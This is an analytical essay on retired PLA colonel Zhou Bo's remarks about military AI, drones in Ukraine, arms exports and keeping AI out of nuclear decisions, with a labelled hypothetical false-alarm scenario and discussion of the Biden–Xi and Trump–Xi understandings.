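# Zhou Bo on AI in warfare, autonomous weapons and the lessons of Ukraine

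## Who Zhou Bo is and what he has said about AI and war

Zhou Bo (周波) is a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, who often comments in English on war and security. He expects armies to fight more and more with drones. He wants China and the United States to keep artificial intelligence (AI) out of nuclear weapons. He also thinks the two countries, as the dominant AI powers, should lead in writing the rules for military AI.

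Zhou has never developed his views on AI and war into a doctrine. Most of his writing is about Taiwan, the South China Sea, Russia, NATO and relations with Washington, and his known remarks on military AI are few and short. The capacity in which he is speaking therefore matters, as does whether a given sentence is his own or a paraphrase.

### A military diplomat

Zhou joined the PLA in 1979 and first served in the air force command in Guangzhou. From 1993 he worked on foreign affairs at the defence ministry. He started as a staff officer, became deputy director general of two bureaus in the ministry's foreign affairs office, and later directed its Centre for Security Cooperation, according to *Zhou Bo*, a biography published by his current employer, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He retired in 2020, after 41 years in the military,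 and became a senior fellow at CISS.

Zhou has had a diplomat's career. His first degree was from an air force engineering college, but his postgraduate degree, from Cambridge, is in international relations, and his official biography lists no post in which he designed or tested weapons. Zhou (2025), in *Should the World Fear China?*, a collection of his essays, also describes his life as "not one of a scholar". His first-hand knowledge is of how two militaries that distrust each other try, and fail, to agree on rules. He told The Wire China, a news magazine, in June 2025 that he once led a delegation to the Pentagon to discuss the South China Sea. The two sides could not agree on how international maritime law applied to them. That experience gives some weight to his opinions on what Beijing and Washington could negotiate about AI, but much less to his forecasts about drones, on which he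 is one of many informed observers.

He now speaks as a retired officer, and in the acknowledgements to his book he calls its views "completely mine", but he still has ties to the PLA. According to the CISS biography, he speaks as a PLA delegate at the Shangri-La Dialogue, the yearly defence meeting in Singapore, and supervises foreign officers at the PLA's National Defense University. He also began writing in 2013, seven years before he retired, so he wrote some of the book's essays as a serving officer. Pat Cox, a former president of the European Parliament, counted him among "the leading voices of soft Chinese diplomacy" in a cover endorsement reprinted in Pekingnology's *Zhou Bo on Should the World Fear China?* George Yeo, a former foreign minister of Singapore, wrote for the same cover that Zhou's perspective is "shorn of propaganda". Cover endorsements are advertising, but Cox's is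 the more useful description, because Zhou defends most of Beijing's positions, though in a looser and more personal way than a ministry spokesman could.

Zhou sometimes goes beyond defending government policies. In the introduction to his book, he remarked that a larger Chinese nuclear arsenal would be "only a matter of political decision", but did not elaborate. He later recommended one in an interview with The Wire China: "I would suggest that China increase its nuclear weapons arsenal." He did not want parity with the United States, only enough warheads to make it give up the idea that it could win a nuclear war. In the same answer, he said that China should keep its declared policy of no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. The call for more warheads is his own advice to the government, and he worded it that way.

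Zhou tends to say "we" when he is defending what China does, and "I" or "my hope" when he is urging something on Beijing. He switches between them in the middle of an answer, so his pronouns are only a rough guide to which he is doing.

### Four statements, four kinds of source

The earliest dated record of Zhou's views on AI and modern war is an interview of 29 April 2024 in the South China Morning Post, the Hong Kong newspaper that first published half the essays in his book. CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP* summarizes the interview without quoting him directly, and covers AI in one sentence. In the summary, Zhou takes Russia's resilience in Ukraine as a reminder that the paradigm of warfare has changed. He then says that AI could play a key role in future conflicts, and that China and the United States need to keep it out of "key military areas, including nuclear weapons".

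The word "including" in the summary implies that Zhou had other areas in mind besides nuclear weapons, but a reader cannot tell which ones, or whether he used the word himself. CISS has no obvious reason to misreport its own fellow, so any inaccuracy more likely came from a summariser tidying a spoken answer into a position.

The same newspaper published a second long interview with Zhou, by Shi Jiangtao, on 1 December 2025, which covered the lessons of Ukraine among several other subjects. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, included it in a reading list under the headline "Taiwan is a complicated issue, but the way out is simple". Interviewers typically ask Zhou mainly about Taiwan and spend less time on war technology.

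Zhou discussed AI on the Trialogue, a podcast from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Stimson Center's *Zhou Bo* (2026), published on 14 January 2026, is the best source for his views on AI because it is a full transcript. The conversation probably took place about 20 December 2025, as the host, Peter Slezkine, placed it almost exactly eleven months into Donald Trump's second term. Slezkine's final question was whether AI is the foundation of state power in the future or the death knell of human civilisation. Zhou chose neither and said that AI was already changing everybody's life, and that nobody could be fully sure how it might "evolve itself to make our life unpredictable". He then moved to arms sales and fighter aircraft, and made his forecast about drones in that passage. The whole answer runs to about 300 words.

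These are Zhou's own words, but he was speaking in a second language, and the transcript has slips. One passage on Ukraine reads as if China did not want the war to end as soon as possible, though the question he was answering and the surrounding text make clear that he meant the opposite. It would be unwise to base an argument on a single word of the transcript.

As of early December 2026, Zhou's most recent known remark on military AI was one he made on 30 June 2026 at a Tsinghua lecture by Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Carol Yang's South China Morning Post report of 3 July, *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, paraphrases him in one sentence as saying that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. The hosts' account, CISS's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026), reports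 that Zhou presented Geiss with a commemorative plaque but does not mention the remark. The two reports do not conflict, because CISS was writing about its guest and not the discussion, though Yang's is the only source for the remark.

Yang's article also includes views from Geiss that could easily be misattributed to Zhou. Geiss says that countries broadly agree on human control over the use of force and on keeping nuclear command and control outside the reach of AI. Geiss also raises the idea of a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds. Zhou may well agree with all of this, but Yang does not report that he does.

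Other items mention Zhou in connection with AI but add nothing to his views. CISS's *Zhou Bo in BBC interview* mentions Western alarm at China's progress in missiles, nuclear weapons and AI, but that is how the BBC framed the interview. In September 2025 he commented for under two minutes on the uncrewed and AI-based weapons at a military parade in Beijing, in *China's AI military upgrade explained* (2025) from the state broadcaster CGTN. The accompanying text doesn't quote him, and the title is the broadcaster's. Some of the Chinese-language work under his name is translated from English. *中国强大,则"长和平"可期* ("If China is strong, a 'long peace' can be expected"), for example, is a translation of his South China Morning Post essay. It cites false nuclear alarms to argue that luck did more than design to keep the Cold War from becoming a direct war, but its theme is China's peaceful rise, not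 military technology.

### AI in *Should the World Fear China?*

Zhou's book collects 102 essays and opinion pieces that he wrote between 2013 and 2024, but none of its five parts is about technology. They cover relations with the United States, neighbours, China's interests, its international responsibilities, and the future of the international order.

The index lists artificial intelligence on eight of more than 450 pages, five of them in the part on the United States. Several of the eight are also listed under cyberspace, cyberwarfare or outer space, and another is listed under both CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. An index does not show what an author argues, but these overlaps suggest that Zhou treats AI as one more item on the agenda between Beijing and Washington, alongside satellites and hacking. That would fit the two positions he has taken since, on nuclear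 weapons and on who should write the rules.

The index has no entry for drones or autonomous weapons. It lists two pages for uncrewed aerial vehicles, both within the pages on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, an agreement on how naval ships should behave when they meet. Uncrewed aircraft probably come up there as a matter of traffic safety.

The Toda Peace Institute's short biography, *Zhou Bo*, counts more than 180 opinion pieces in English, so the collection leaves out dozens of them. The collection also stops in 2024, before he discussed drones as the future of air power on the podcast.

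### Who picks the target

On the podcast, Zhou uses the word "drone", which covers machines that differ in how much a person still decides when the weapon strikes, the issue at the center of the legal and moral argument.

The US Air Force flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed aircraft. *Killing Me Softly* (MacDonald and Howell, 2020), an article on AI and uncrewed aircraft, includes a photograph of one at an air base in Kuwait and labels it a "remotely piloted aircraft". The label is accurate because the Reaper has a pilot, who sits somewhere else. The crew watches video over a data link, decides what to attack and releases the weapon. If the link fails, the crew can no longer attack anything.

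That weakness is the reason for adding software to the small attack drones now common in Ukraine. A pilot flies the drone towards the front by video, sees a vehicle and marks it on the screen as the target. Software on board then tracks the marked shape and steers the drone over the last stretch, where the pilot's signal is most likely to fail. It can do this even if jamming has cut the radio link. Engineers call this terminal guidance. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview with the defence journalist Shashank Joshi and the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, credits Ukraine with a hit rate above 80 per cent for "low-cost precision systems", but that class includes more than drones with terminal guidance.

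An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, which is decades old. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles, searching for radar signals of a type stored in its memory, and dives on a transmitter when it finds one. People decide to launch it and what type of target it should attack, but nobody picks the particular radar or approves the strike on it.

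Official Chinese writing on drones often discusses autonomous flight, which is different from autonomous attack. In the PLA's newspaper, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *人工智能赋能无人侦察机发展* ("AI empowers the development of uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft"), describe reconnaissance drones that no longer depend on live remote control and can plan their own routes, classify targets, rank threats and avoid air defences. Citing foreign media, the article also reports that in June 2026 a Russian drone located Ukrainian aircraft on an airfield and guided fire onto them within tens of seconds. Such a drone may leave very little time for human judgement even though it does not fire on the target itself. Neither the article's argument nor its enthusiasm should be attributed to Zhou.

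In *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast from January, Bateman and Feldstein (2026) still discussed why full autonomy had not appeared, in a year when drones were a defining weapon in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. Paul Scharre, an American specialist on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he expects a shift to swarms of autonomous drones in the air, at sea and on land, but over several decades.

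Zhou has not said which of these machines he means. On the podcast he went straight from Chinese and American dominance in AI to predicting that drones will do more of the fighting, and he cited an official Chinese video of a J-20 fighter flying in formation with a drone. A drone in formation could be following a pilot's orders throughout, or it could be choosing its own targets. In the podcast transcript, the CISS summary and Yang's report, he does not define an autonomous weapon or say whether a machine may decide to kill a person.

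## Ukraine, drones and the future arms market

Zhou's explanation of the war in Ukraine, that Russia is big enough to outlast its opponent, has barely changed since the war's second year. In March 2023 he told Maçães, in *An Insider’s Perspective on China’s Strategy in Ukraine*, an interview for TIME, that Russia could not win the war but would not lose it either. He cited its size and nuclear arsenal, and said it could not risk withdrawing. He added that Western support for Ukraine might fade if the fighting became a war of attrition. He also criticized the Russian army for attacking from too many directions, with poor communications and supply, and for directing the war from Moscow with no commander at the front.

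By April 2024, according to CISS's summary of his South China Morning Post interview, Zhou thought Ukraine would struggle to recover its lost territory and that its odds were getting worse as the West dithered over aid. In the same interview, he took Russia's economic and military resilience as a reminder that the paradigm of warfare had changed. On the Stimson Center's podcast in January 2026, he said that Russia had the upper hand, so Putin was in no hurry. Two men may both be bleeding, he said, but the bigger one can stand to bleed more. He expected Russia to end up with Luhansk and Donetsk and to leave other regions to negotiation.

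These statements don't obviously fit together. Absorbing losses is one of the oldest ways to win a war, so it seems strange that the bigger country should win that way if warfare has changed in kind. Zhao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences, read the same war differently in *Evolving Forms of War*. Zhao contrasts "mechanized warfare", fought mainly with large platforms such as tanks and aircraft, with "information warfare", which links those platforms in a system with cheap tools such as drones and social media. Zhao credits Ukraine with using the newer kind to destroy Russian platforms with precision strikes, whereas Zhou found his evidence of change on the Russian side.

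A remark Zhou made about a different war suggests how he might combine technology and endurance in one explanation. In an earlier episode of the Stimson Center's podcast, from early 2025, the host asked why China's navy had done nothing about Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea. Zhou's answer was mainly political, but he also described a supply problem. A warship under repeated drone attack has to keep firing missiles, and it carries a limited number. China's base in Djibouti stores none, and the round trip home takes about a month. On this view, drones have changed war by giving the advantage to the country that can keep replacing its losses for longer. Zhou hasn't made this argument about Ukraine, though, so it is only a charitable reading of him.

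Zhou's comparison also leaves out what drones do for the smaller side. David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, told CBS News after his tenth wartime trip to Ukraine that Russia "no longer has the upper hand". Melnychenko reports in *Petraeus stated that the US must learn* that Petraeus thinks Ukraine is making up for its shortage of people by using drones systematically. Petraeus is hardly a neutral observer, but the mechanism is plausible. If drones can hold ground that would otherwise need soldiers, the smaller side loses soldiers more slowly.

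The war has not settled the disagreement. Russian experts had told Zhou that the two sides would need a few months to resolve their differences over Trump's peace plan. The war was still going on at the end of October 2026, when a Russian jet-powered drone killed 15 people at Dnipro railway station, as *Vladimir Putin the Reluctant Humanitarian Warlord* (2026) describes. So far, events fit Zhou's 2023 view, that Russia could neither win nor lose, better than his later claim that it had the upper hand.

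### Many drones, little autonomy

Zhou is right that armies will fight more with drones, although this was a safe prediction by January 2026. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a podcast discussion from October 2025, attributes roughly 80 per cent of casualties in Ukraine to drones. It also describes drones and artillery as symbiotic, so the figure doesn't mean that artillery no longer matters.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that follows the war closely, found in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. Both armies were equipping more of their drones with software trained for one narrow job, such as staying locked on a vehicle that a pilot has picked. Software that finds and picks targets itself and adapts to changing conditions was mostly still in trials.

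Both armies want onboard software mainly to counter jamming, but it has been hard to get working. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". The cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres, and the software had trouble following moving targets. Russia had also placed its jammers along the front line instead of around likely targets, so a drone could lose contact with its pilot soon after launch, long before it was close enough to lock on. Longer-range fixed-wing drones did better.

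Both armies found a simpler answer to jamming in fibre-optic cable. The drone unspools a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the video without being affected by radio jamming. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and a cable can snag and limits the drone's range. But from mid-2024 these drones let Russia strike armoured vehicles precisely, and they were simple enough to make in large numbers. A year later Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production. One of the best answers to jamming has been a cable and a human pilot, which is awkward for anyone who, like Zhou, moves directly from leadership in AI to a future of drones.

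Both sides were also testing more ambitious systems. The Institute for the Study of War cites reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 experimental drones a day, in groups of two to six, which found, classified and chose their own targets without an operator approving the strike. If the reports are accurate, these were fully autonomous weapons. Ukraine was testing a "mothership" that could carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to the country's digital minister, use them to find and strike targets on its own. The institute was unsure how autonomous either side's motherships were.

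Since then, drones have reportedly gained more in speed and numbers than in autonomy. Ukraine went from making thousands of drones to millions in about four years, according to ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. The Russian reconnaissance drone of June 2026 was fast, but it was finding targets for other weapons. The institute had predicted that AI drones would not replace cheap piloted ones within months, and Bateman and Feldstein's podcast suggests that they still had not done so by January 2026.

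The PLA is studying the drone war closely, and *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how it turns the lessons into training, procurement and hardware. Zhou himself discussed how recent wars are shaping China's military modernisation in a China-US Focus video interview, *From Rivalry to 'Coopetition'* (2026). Some of the lessons concern command rather than equipment. *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (DroneXL, 2026) reports that writers in the PLA's newspaper have argued drone war moves too fast for China's chain of command. They point to Delta, the Ukrainian software that pools information from drones, satellites and frontline units and shares it with every level of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers decide for themselves. Zhou found a similar fault in Russia's army in 2023. *How Ukraine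 Is Shaping China's Approach to Warfighting* (Hooper, 2025), a video by a retired American general, also warns that technology alone does not guarantee military success.

### A market for two

Zhou predicts that the United States and China alone will dominate international arms sales. On the Stimson Center's podcast, he said many countries will keep buying American weapons because they are reliable and combat-tested, and American allies will also buy them to be politically correct, despite the price. He said Chinese weapons are reliable too, and some now have a combat record, citing drones in the Middle East and fighters in the clash between India and Pakistan. He added that the United States and China dominate the application of AI, while one hears little from Japan or Europe, so wars will increasingly be fought with drones.

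Zhou doesn't explain why being good at AI should make a country good at selling drones. It would if buyers were mainly paying for software that picks out targets or coordinates a swarm. The Institute for the Study of War notes that this kind of AI takes complex algorithms, a lot of computing power, large stores of data and long testing, and few countries have the resources for all of that. If buyers mainly want cheap machines in huge numbers, the AI leaders have much less of an advantage. The narrow software now in use needs little computing power, and Ukraine has built its own largely from commercial and open-source technology. Chinese commentators on the war have also noticed the appeal of cheap weapons. The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*, a study of the PLA's lessons from Ukraine, describes a shift towards agile, low-cost weapons after the success of small attack drones.

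Ukraine also has more combat data than either of the two leaders Zhou names, and its pooled data may give it an advantage in training AI drones. China's effort to learn from the war is the most systematic of any outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026), but it can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting.

The export figures support only the American half of the forecast. Zhou ranked China fourth, behind the United States, France and Russia, which was right when he spoke but soon went out of date. In March 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the standard source for such figures, estimated that the American share of major arms exports had risen to 42 per cent in 2021–25, from 36 per cent in the previous five years. France had 9.8 per cent, Russia 6.8, Germany 5.7 and China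 5.6, according to Defaiya's *SIPRI* (2026). Germany had overtaken China partly because of the arms it sent to Ukraine, DW noted. China's share had hardly changed from 5.5 per cent five years earlier, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Trends in Arms Transfers*.

Zhou could reply that these figures describe the past and, because they cover major arms, probably miss most small drones. Some evidence supports him. Harici's *China launches major drills around Taiwan following record US arms deal*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China's sales to Africa have expanded to include combat drones and air defences, at the expense of France and other Western suppliers. According to the China Global South Project (2025), a US congressional commission said that Beijing had used the India–Pakistan clash of May 2025 to test and advertise its weapons. The commission meant this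 as a criticism, but it supports Zhou's point that Chinese arms now have a combat record as a selling point.

Other countries are selling drones too. Iran is under heavy sanctions and is not regarded as an AI leader, yet its share of major arms exports rose from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and 73 per cent of its exports went to Russia, according to SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026). Turkey sold its Bayraktar TB2 armed drone to Ukraine before the full-scale invasion and has also sold it in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in Europe. Ukraine's share fell from 1.0 to 0.3 per cent, presumably because it needs its weapons at home, but it has expertise to offer. *A Strategic Learning Deficit* (Ryan, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement in which President Zelensky offered other countries help against Iranian-designed Shahed drones.

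None of these three is about to displace the United States in the overall ranking, which depends heavily on jets and warships, but they make a two-country market in cheap drones unlikely. Even America's place in that market is uncertain. Bateman and Feldstein ask whether the United States has fallen behind in a class of weapon it pioneered. Zhou's forecast is more plausible for large, highly autonomous aircraft, if armies come to want them.

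### Indonesia's French jets

Zhou illustrated his forecast with Indonesia, which he said was buying both the French Rafale fighter and the Chinese J-10. The transcript is muddled here, but he seems to have said that Indonesia would wait about five years for its Rafales, that its pilots would need another five to train, and that in ten years perhaps a third of aircraft would be drones. He seems to have meant that crewed fighters take so long to bring into service that drones will overtake them.

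The first Rafales arrived much sooner than that. Three landed in Indonesia on 23 January 2026, nine days after the podcast came out. Indonesian pilots flew them in, and the aircraft were ready for operational use, according to Asian Defence Journal's *Indonesia Induct First Rafale Fighters*. Jakarta had signed its first contract, for six jets, in September 2022, about three years and four months before they arrived. Arab News' *Indonesia receives first Rafale advanced fighter jets from France* (2026) reported that another three were due later in 2026.

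Zhou's figure of ten years may still be reasonable for the whole programme. *Indonesia Welcomes Its First Rafale Fighters* (Guillot, 2026) reports that Indonesia has ordered as many as 42 Rafales and that the first three are two-seaters, which it will use mainly for training crews. A full fleet with experienced pilots is years away. But Indonesia is already flying its new jets, so it has less reason to skip them and wait for drones.

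Indonesia is a strange choice, because the jets it has received come from France, one of the exporters that Zhou expects to fade. In mid-2025 the China Global South Project still treated Indonesia's purchase of the J-10 as an open question. It reported that Chinese military watchers were surprised when Jakarta, despite the publicity around the J-10C's performance, signed a defence agreement with France that included Rafales. If drones will make the Rafale obsolete before its pilots are ready, they will presumably do the same to the J-10.

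As for the third of aircraft that will be drones, Zhou did not say whose aircraft he meant or what counts as one. If small quadcopters count, Ukraine passed that mark long ago. If he meant aircraft that could do a fighter's job, a third within ten years would be a huge change, and a video of one drone flying beside a J-20 is thin evidence for it. (He may have had in mind a PLA Air Force film about bringing uncrewed aircraft into the fleet, which Morris, Gao and Cheng (2025), in *PLA Watch*, discuss.)

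### Chinese parts on both sides

Zhou has denied for years that China arms Russia. In 2023 he told Maçães that it was "totally impossible". In The Wire China's *Zhou Bo on Whether We Should Fear China* (2025), he said China was not providing lethal weapons, and that if it were sending military supplies, somebody would have found out. On the Stimson Center's podcast he said China had been very careful not to sell Russia any military equipment. He said China exports the same things as before the war, but in larger quantities because Russia can no longer buy them from Europe. He also has a reason to want the war over. In *What the Crisis in Ukraine Reveals* (2022), he complained that it had seriously harmed China's interests in Europe.

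His denial depends on what counts as military equipment. Many of the goods in dispute are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, and Zhou says that one has to assume the civilian use first. He compares them to fuel, which becomes a military product only when somebody puts it in a military truck. That is a fair starting point, but trade patterns sometimes give reason to doubt the civilian explanation. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2024) reported a surge in exports of bearings and judged that they were likely for use in tanks. The reported annual increase in exports to Kyrgyzstan was 2,492 per cent, far more than the growth of that country's civilian economy.

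Drone parts are even harder to classify, because a motor or camera for a hobby drone also works in one that carries a bomb. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese components and commercial drones from the Chinese company DJI are shaping the battlefield. Ukraine's drone industry still depends partly on China, so Chinese parts reach both armies and the trade can't be described simply as support for Russia. But some accusations go beyond selling parts. In October 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned two Chinese companies that it accused of helping to produce the Garpiya, a Russian long-range attack drone. If the Treasury is right, Zhou's denial could still be accurate about the Chinese government, but not about every Chinese firm.

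The denial is also hard to reconcile with Zhou's own account of the war. If the side that can endure losses for longer wins, China's increased sales of the same goods to Russia matter a great deal, because larger supplies let a country keep fighting even if they include no weapons.

Zhou's market forecast was about finished weapons, but the trade in parts suggests a better version of it. China and the United States look much harder to replace as suppliers of components than as sellers of finished weapons. The experimental Russian swarm drone that the Institute for the Study of War describes relies heavily on foreign components and processes video on a Jetson module from the American company Nvidia. Dozens of countries may end up assembling and selling drones while still depending on Chinese parts and American chips.

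## Decision speed, escalation and the chance of war

Zhou set his clearest limit on military AI in an April 2024 interview, saying that China and the United States must keep it out of key military areas, including nuclear weapons. According to CISS's summary of the interview, he also stressed that the two countries' militaries need to talk, and called on nuclear-armed states to work towards a consensus on no first use.

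The same reasoning supports both ideas, although the summary doesn't link them. Zhou (2024) argued in *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction*, an essay co-published with Foreign Policy, that nuclear powers will not ban their weapons soon or cut their arsenals while they compete so hard. He therefore wants them to agree on how they may use the weapons rather than how many they may own. An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear weapons would be of the same kind, although the essay never mentions AI.

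Zhou would start with a mutual no-first-use pledge between China and the United States. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first since its first nuclear test in 1964, and it already has a mutual pledge with Russia. A deal with Washington might then persuade the Europeans to join. As a precedent, he cites the agreement China and the United States made in June 1998, shortly after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, to stop targeting each other with theirs. Zhou admits that this was largely symbolic and that nobody could verify it, but two years later all five permanent members of the UN Security Council made a similar statement.

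Verification is harder for AI, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the software inside a command post. Zhou seems aware of this. Williams (2024), a disarmament campaigner, reports in *A Chinese Perspective on the Path to Nuclear Disarmament* that he said in an October 2024 talk that strategic stability would come from a policy of "trust and verify" for AI, cyber and outer space as well as nuclear weapons. She does not record how he would verify anything about AI, but she does report that he called a no-first-use pledge "clearly verifiable", which is too optimistic. The best outward sign of such a pledge is that a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, and Zhou concedes in his own essay that China may now keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

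No first use also reduces the need for AI that speeds up decisions, because a country that will fire only after a nuclear attack has hit it does not have to decide within minutes of a warning. But it does need enough of its missiles to survive the attack, and the Chinese military is worried about that. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies in which researchers express fear that AI will help American forces find, track and destroy China's missiles. Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a rival's forecast and may be wrong, but fear of it can still affect Chinese policy.

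China could respond by building more warheads, as Zhou has recommended for a slightly different reason. It has about 620, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed. A larger arsenal would make Zhou's pledge easier to keep. China could instead prepare to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. That would bring back the rush that the pledge is supposed to avoid. It would also make it more tempting to have AI process early-warning data, which the Jamestown Foundation lists among AI's possible uses in nuclear command systems.

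### What Biden and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such agreement between the two countries. Beijing had resisted making a public declaration until then, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Zhou had asked for a limit on nuclear AI more than six months before his government declared one.

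The agreement is nonbinding and covers only the final decision, not the systems that inform the person making it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains why those systems matter. He is a retired US Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's first big effort to use AI on surveillance video, and he describes a nuclear decision as the end of a long process of monitoring, planning and consultation. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and a huge number of ordinary sensors, intelligence systems and networks feed into them. AI in any of these could shape what a president believes without the president knowing it was involved.

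Taken literally, Zhou's limit would cover much of this, since a system that warns of nuclear attack surely belongs to a key military area. Neither government is likely to accept so broad a limit. A commentary from Zhou's own centre, CISS, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and recommends seeking red lines that both sides could accept. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that both countries have been exploring AI in these systems. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into them. But he also quotes the general then in charge of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making".

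Neither government appears to have withdrawn the 2024 statement, though both now prefer other wording. SIPRI (2026) points out that China's 2025 white paper on arms control returned to an older phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems". A defence ministry spokesman used it again in March, in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The phrase covers more than nuclear weapons, but Beijing can decide which systems are relevant.

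Xi also raised AI with Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026. He said the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Unlike the 2024 statement, this goes beyond nuclear weapons. But a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, nobody has defined "major", and the wording comes from a television interview. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to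 keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### A false alarm, step by step

Zhou has written about the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War. The following case and its numbers are fictional, but they show how AI could make such an alarm more dangerous even with a human in charge throughout.

Two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a crisis after a collision at sea. A's early-warning software misclassifies a fire at a fuel depot in B as a missile launch. A second program, which ranks threats for A's generals, uses the first program's output as one of its inputs, so it also reports an attack. A's president now sees two warnings that both stem from the same error.

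How much she should believe the two programs depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of this crisis is 1 in 10,000, each program raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and neither would miss a real attack. After one warning, the chance that the attack is real is about 1 in 11, because false alarms are ten times as common as attacks. If a second, independent program also gave a warning, the chance would rise to 99 per cent. But nobody in the room knows that this second program is repeating the first one's mistake, which means the chance is still about 1 in 11.

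A missile from B would take about half an hour to arrive, and detecting and checking the launch has left the president eight minutes. A third program recommends destroying B's remaining launchers at once. People under this sort of pressure tend to trust machines too much, which Shanahan calls automation bias. Suppose the president resists it and refuses to strike. She only orders A's mobile missile launchers out of their garages as a precaution.

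B's software has been monitoring those garages. It flags the launchers' departure as preparation for an attack and recommends a higher alert, which B's leaders approve. A's sensors detect the alert, which makes the original false alarm look correct. The president now has more reason to make the wrong decision next, and even less time to decide.

Every order in this case came from a human, so both governments could say they had kept the Biden–Xi agreement. A no-first-use pledge would have helped if it had led A to plan to wait out an attack. The promise alone would not be enough, because a leader who fires on a false warning thinks she is firing second. Zhou's essay doesn't deal with this problem. His pledge would need to come with a promise not to launch on warning.

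Chinese military writers are familiar with the danger. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's newspaper published in 2023. The risks they discussed included unintended first strikes and military operations that move faster than political leaders can decide. Paul Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the pace of war might eventually exceed what humans can manage, though this could take several decades.

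Automated escalation may happen sooner in cyber defence. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals from a dialogue that Zhou's centre has run with the Brookings Institution since 2019. One participant, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Jiang wants a military hotline so the governments can tell each other that an incident was an accident or that they are still investigating it.

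Zhou also calls for military talks, and he knows from his own career how hard they are. Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A's president, in the case above, had eight minutes. China and the United States have since agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel will be of little use in a fast crisis unless the Chinese officer at the other end has permission to answer.

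### Maven in the Iran war

AI has already sped up the choice of targets in a conventional war. When the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven combines data from many sources and supports human decisions.

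One American strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare mentions a New York Times report in which US officials said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Even if Maven helped to choose that target, a rule requiring human involvement would probably not have saved the school, because Maven only advises the people who decide. Those people would have needed better information or more time to question what they had.

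PLA researchers have studied the campaign closely. According to Breaking Defense (2026), one of them, Kuang Lasheng, argues that the speed depended on years of spying, mapping and rehearsal before the war, and warns that powerful algorithms are of little use if people feed them unreliable or outdated information. Theorists at China's National University of Defense Technology have written about Maven by name.

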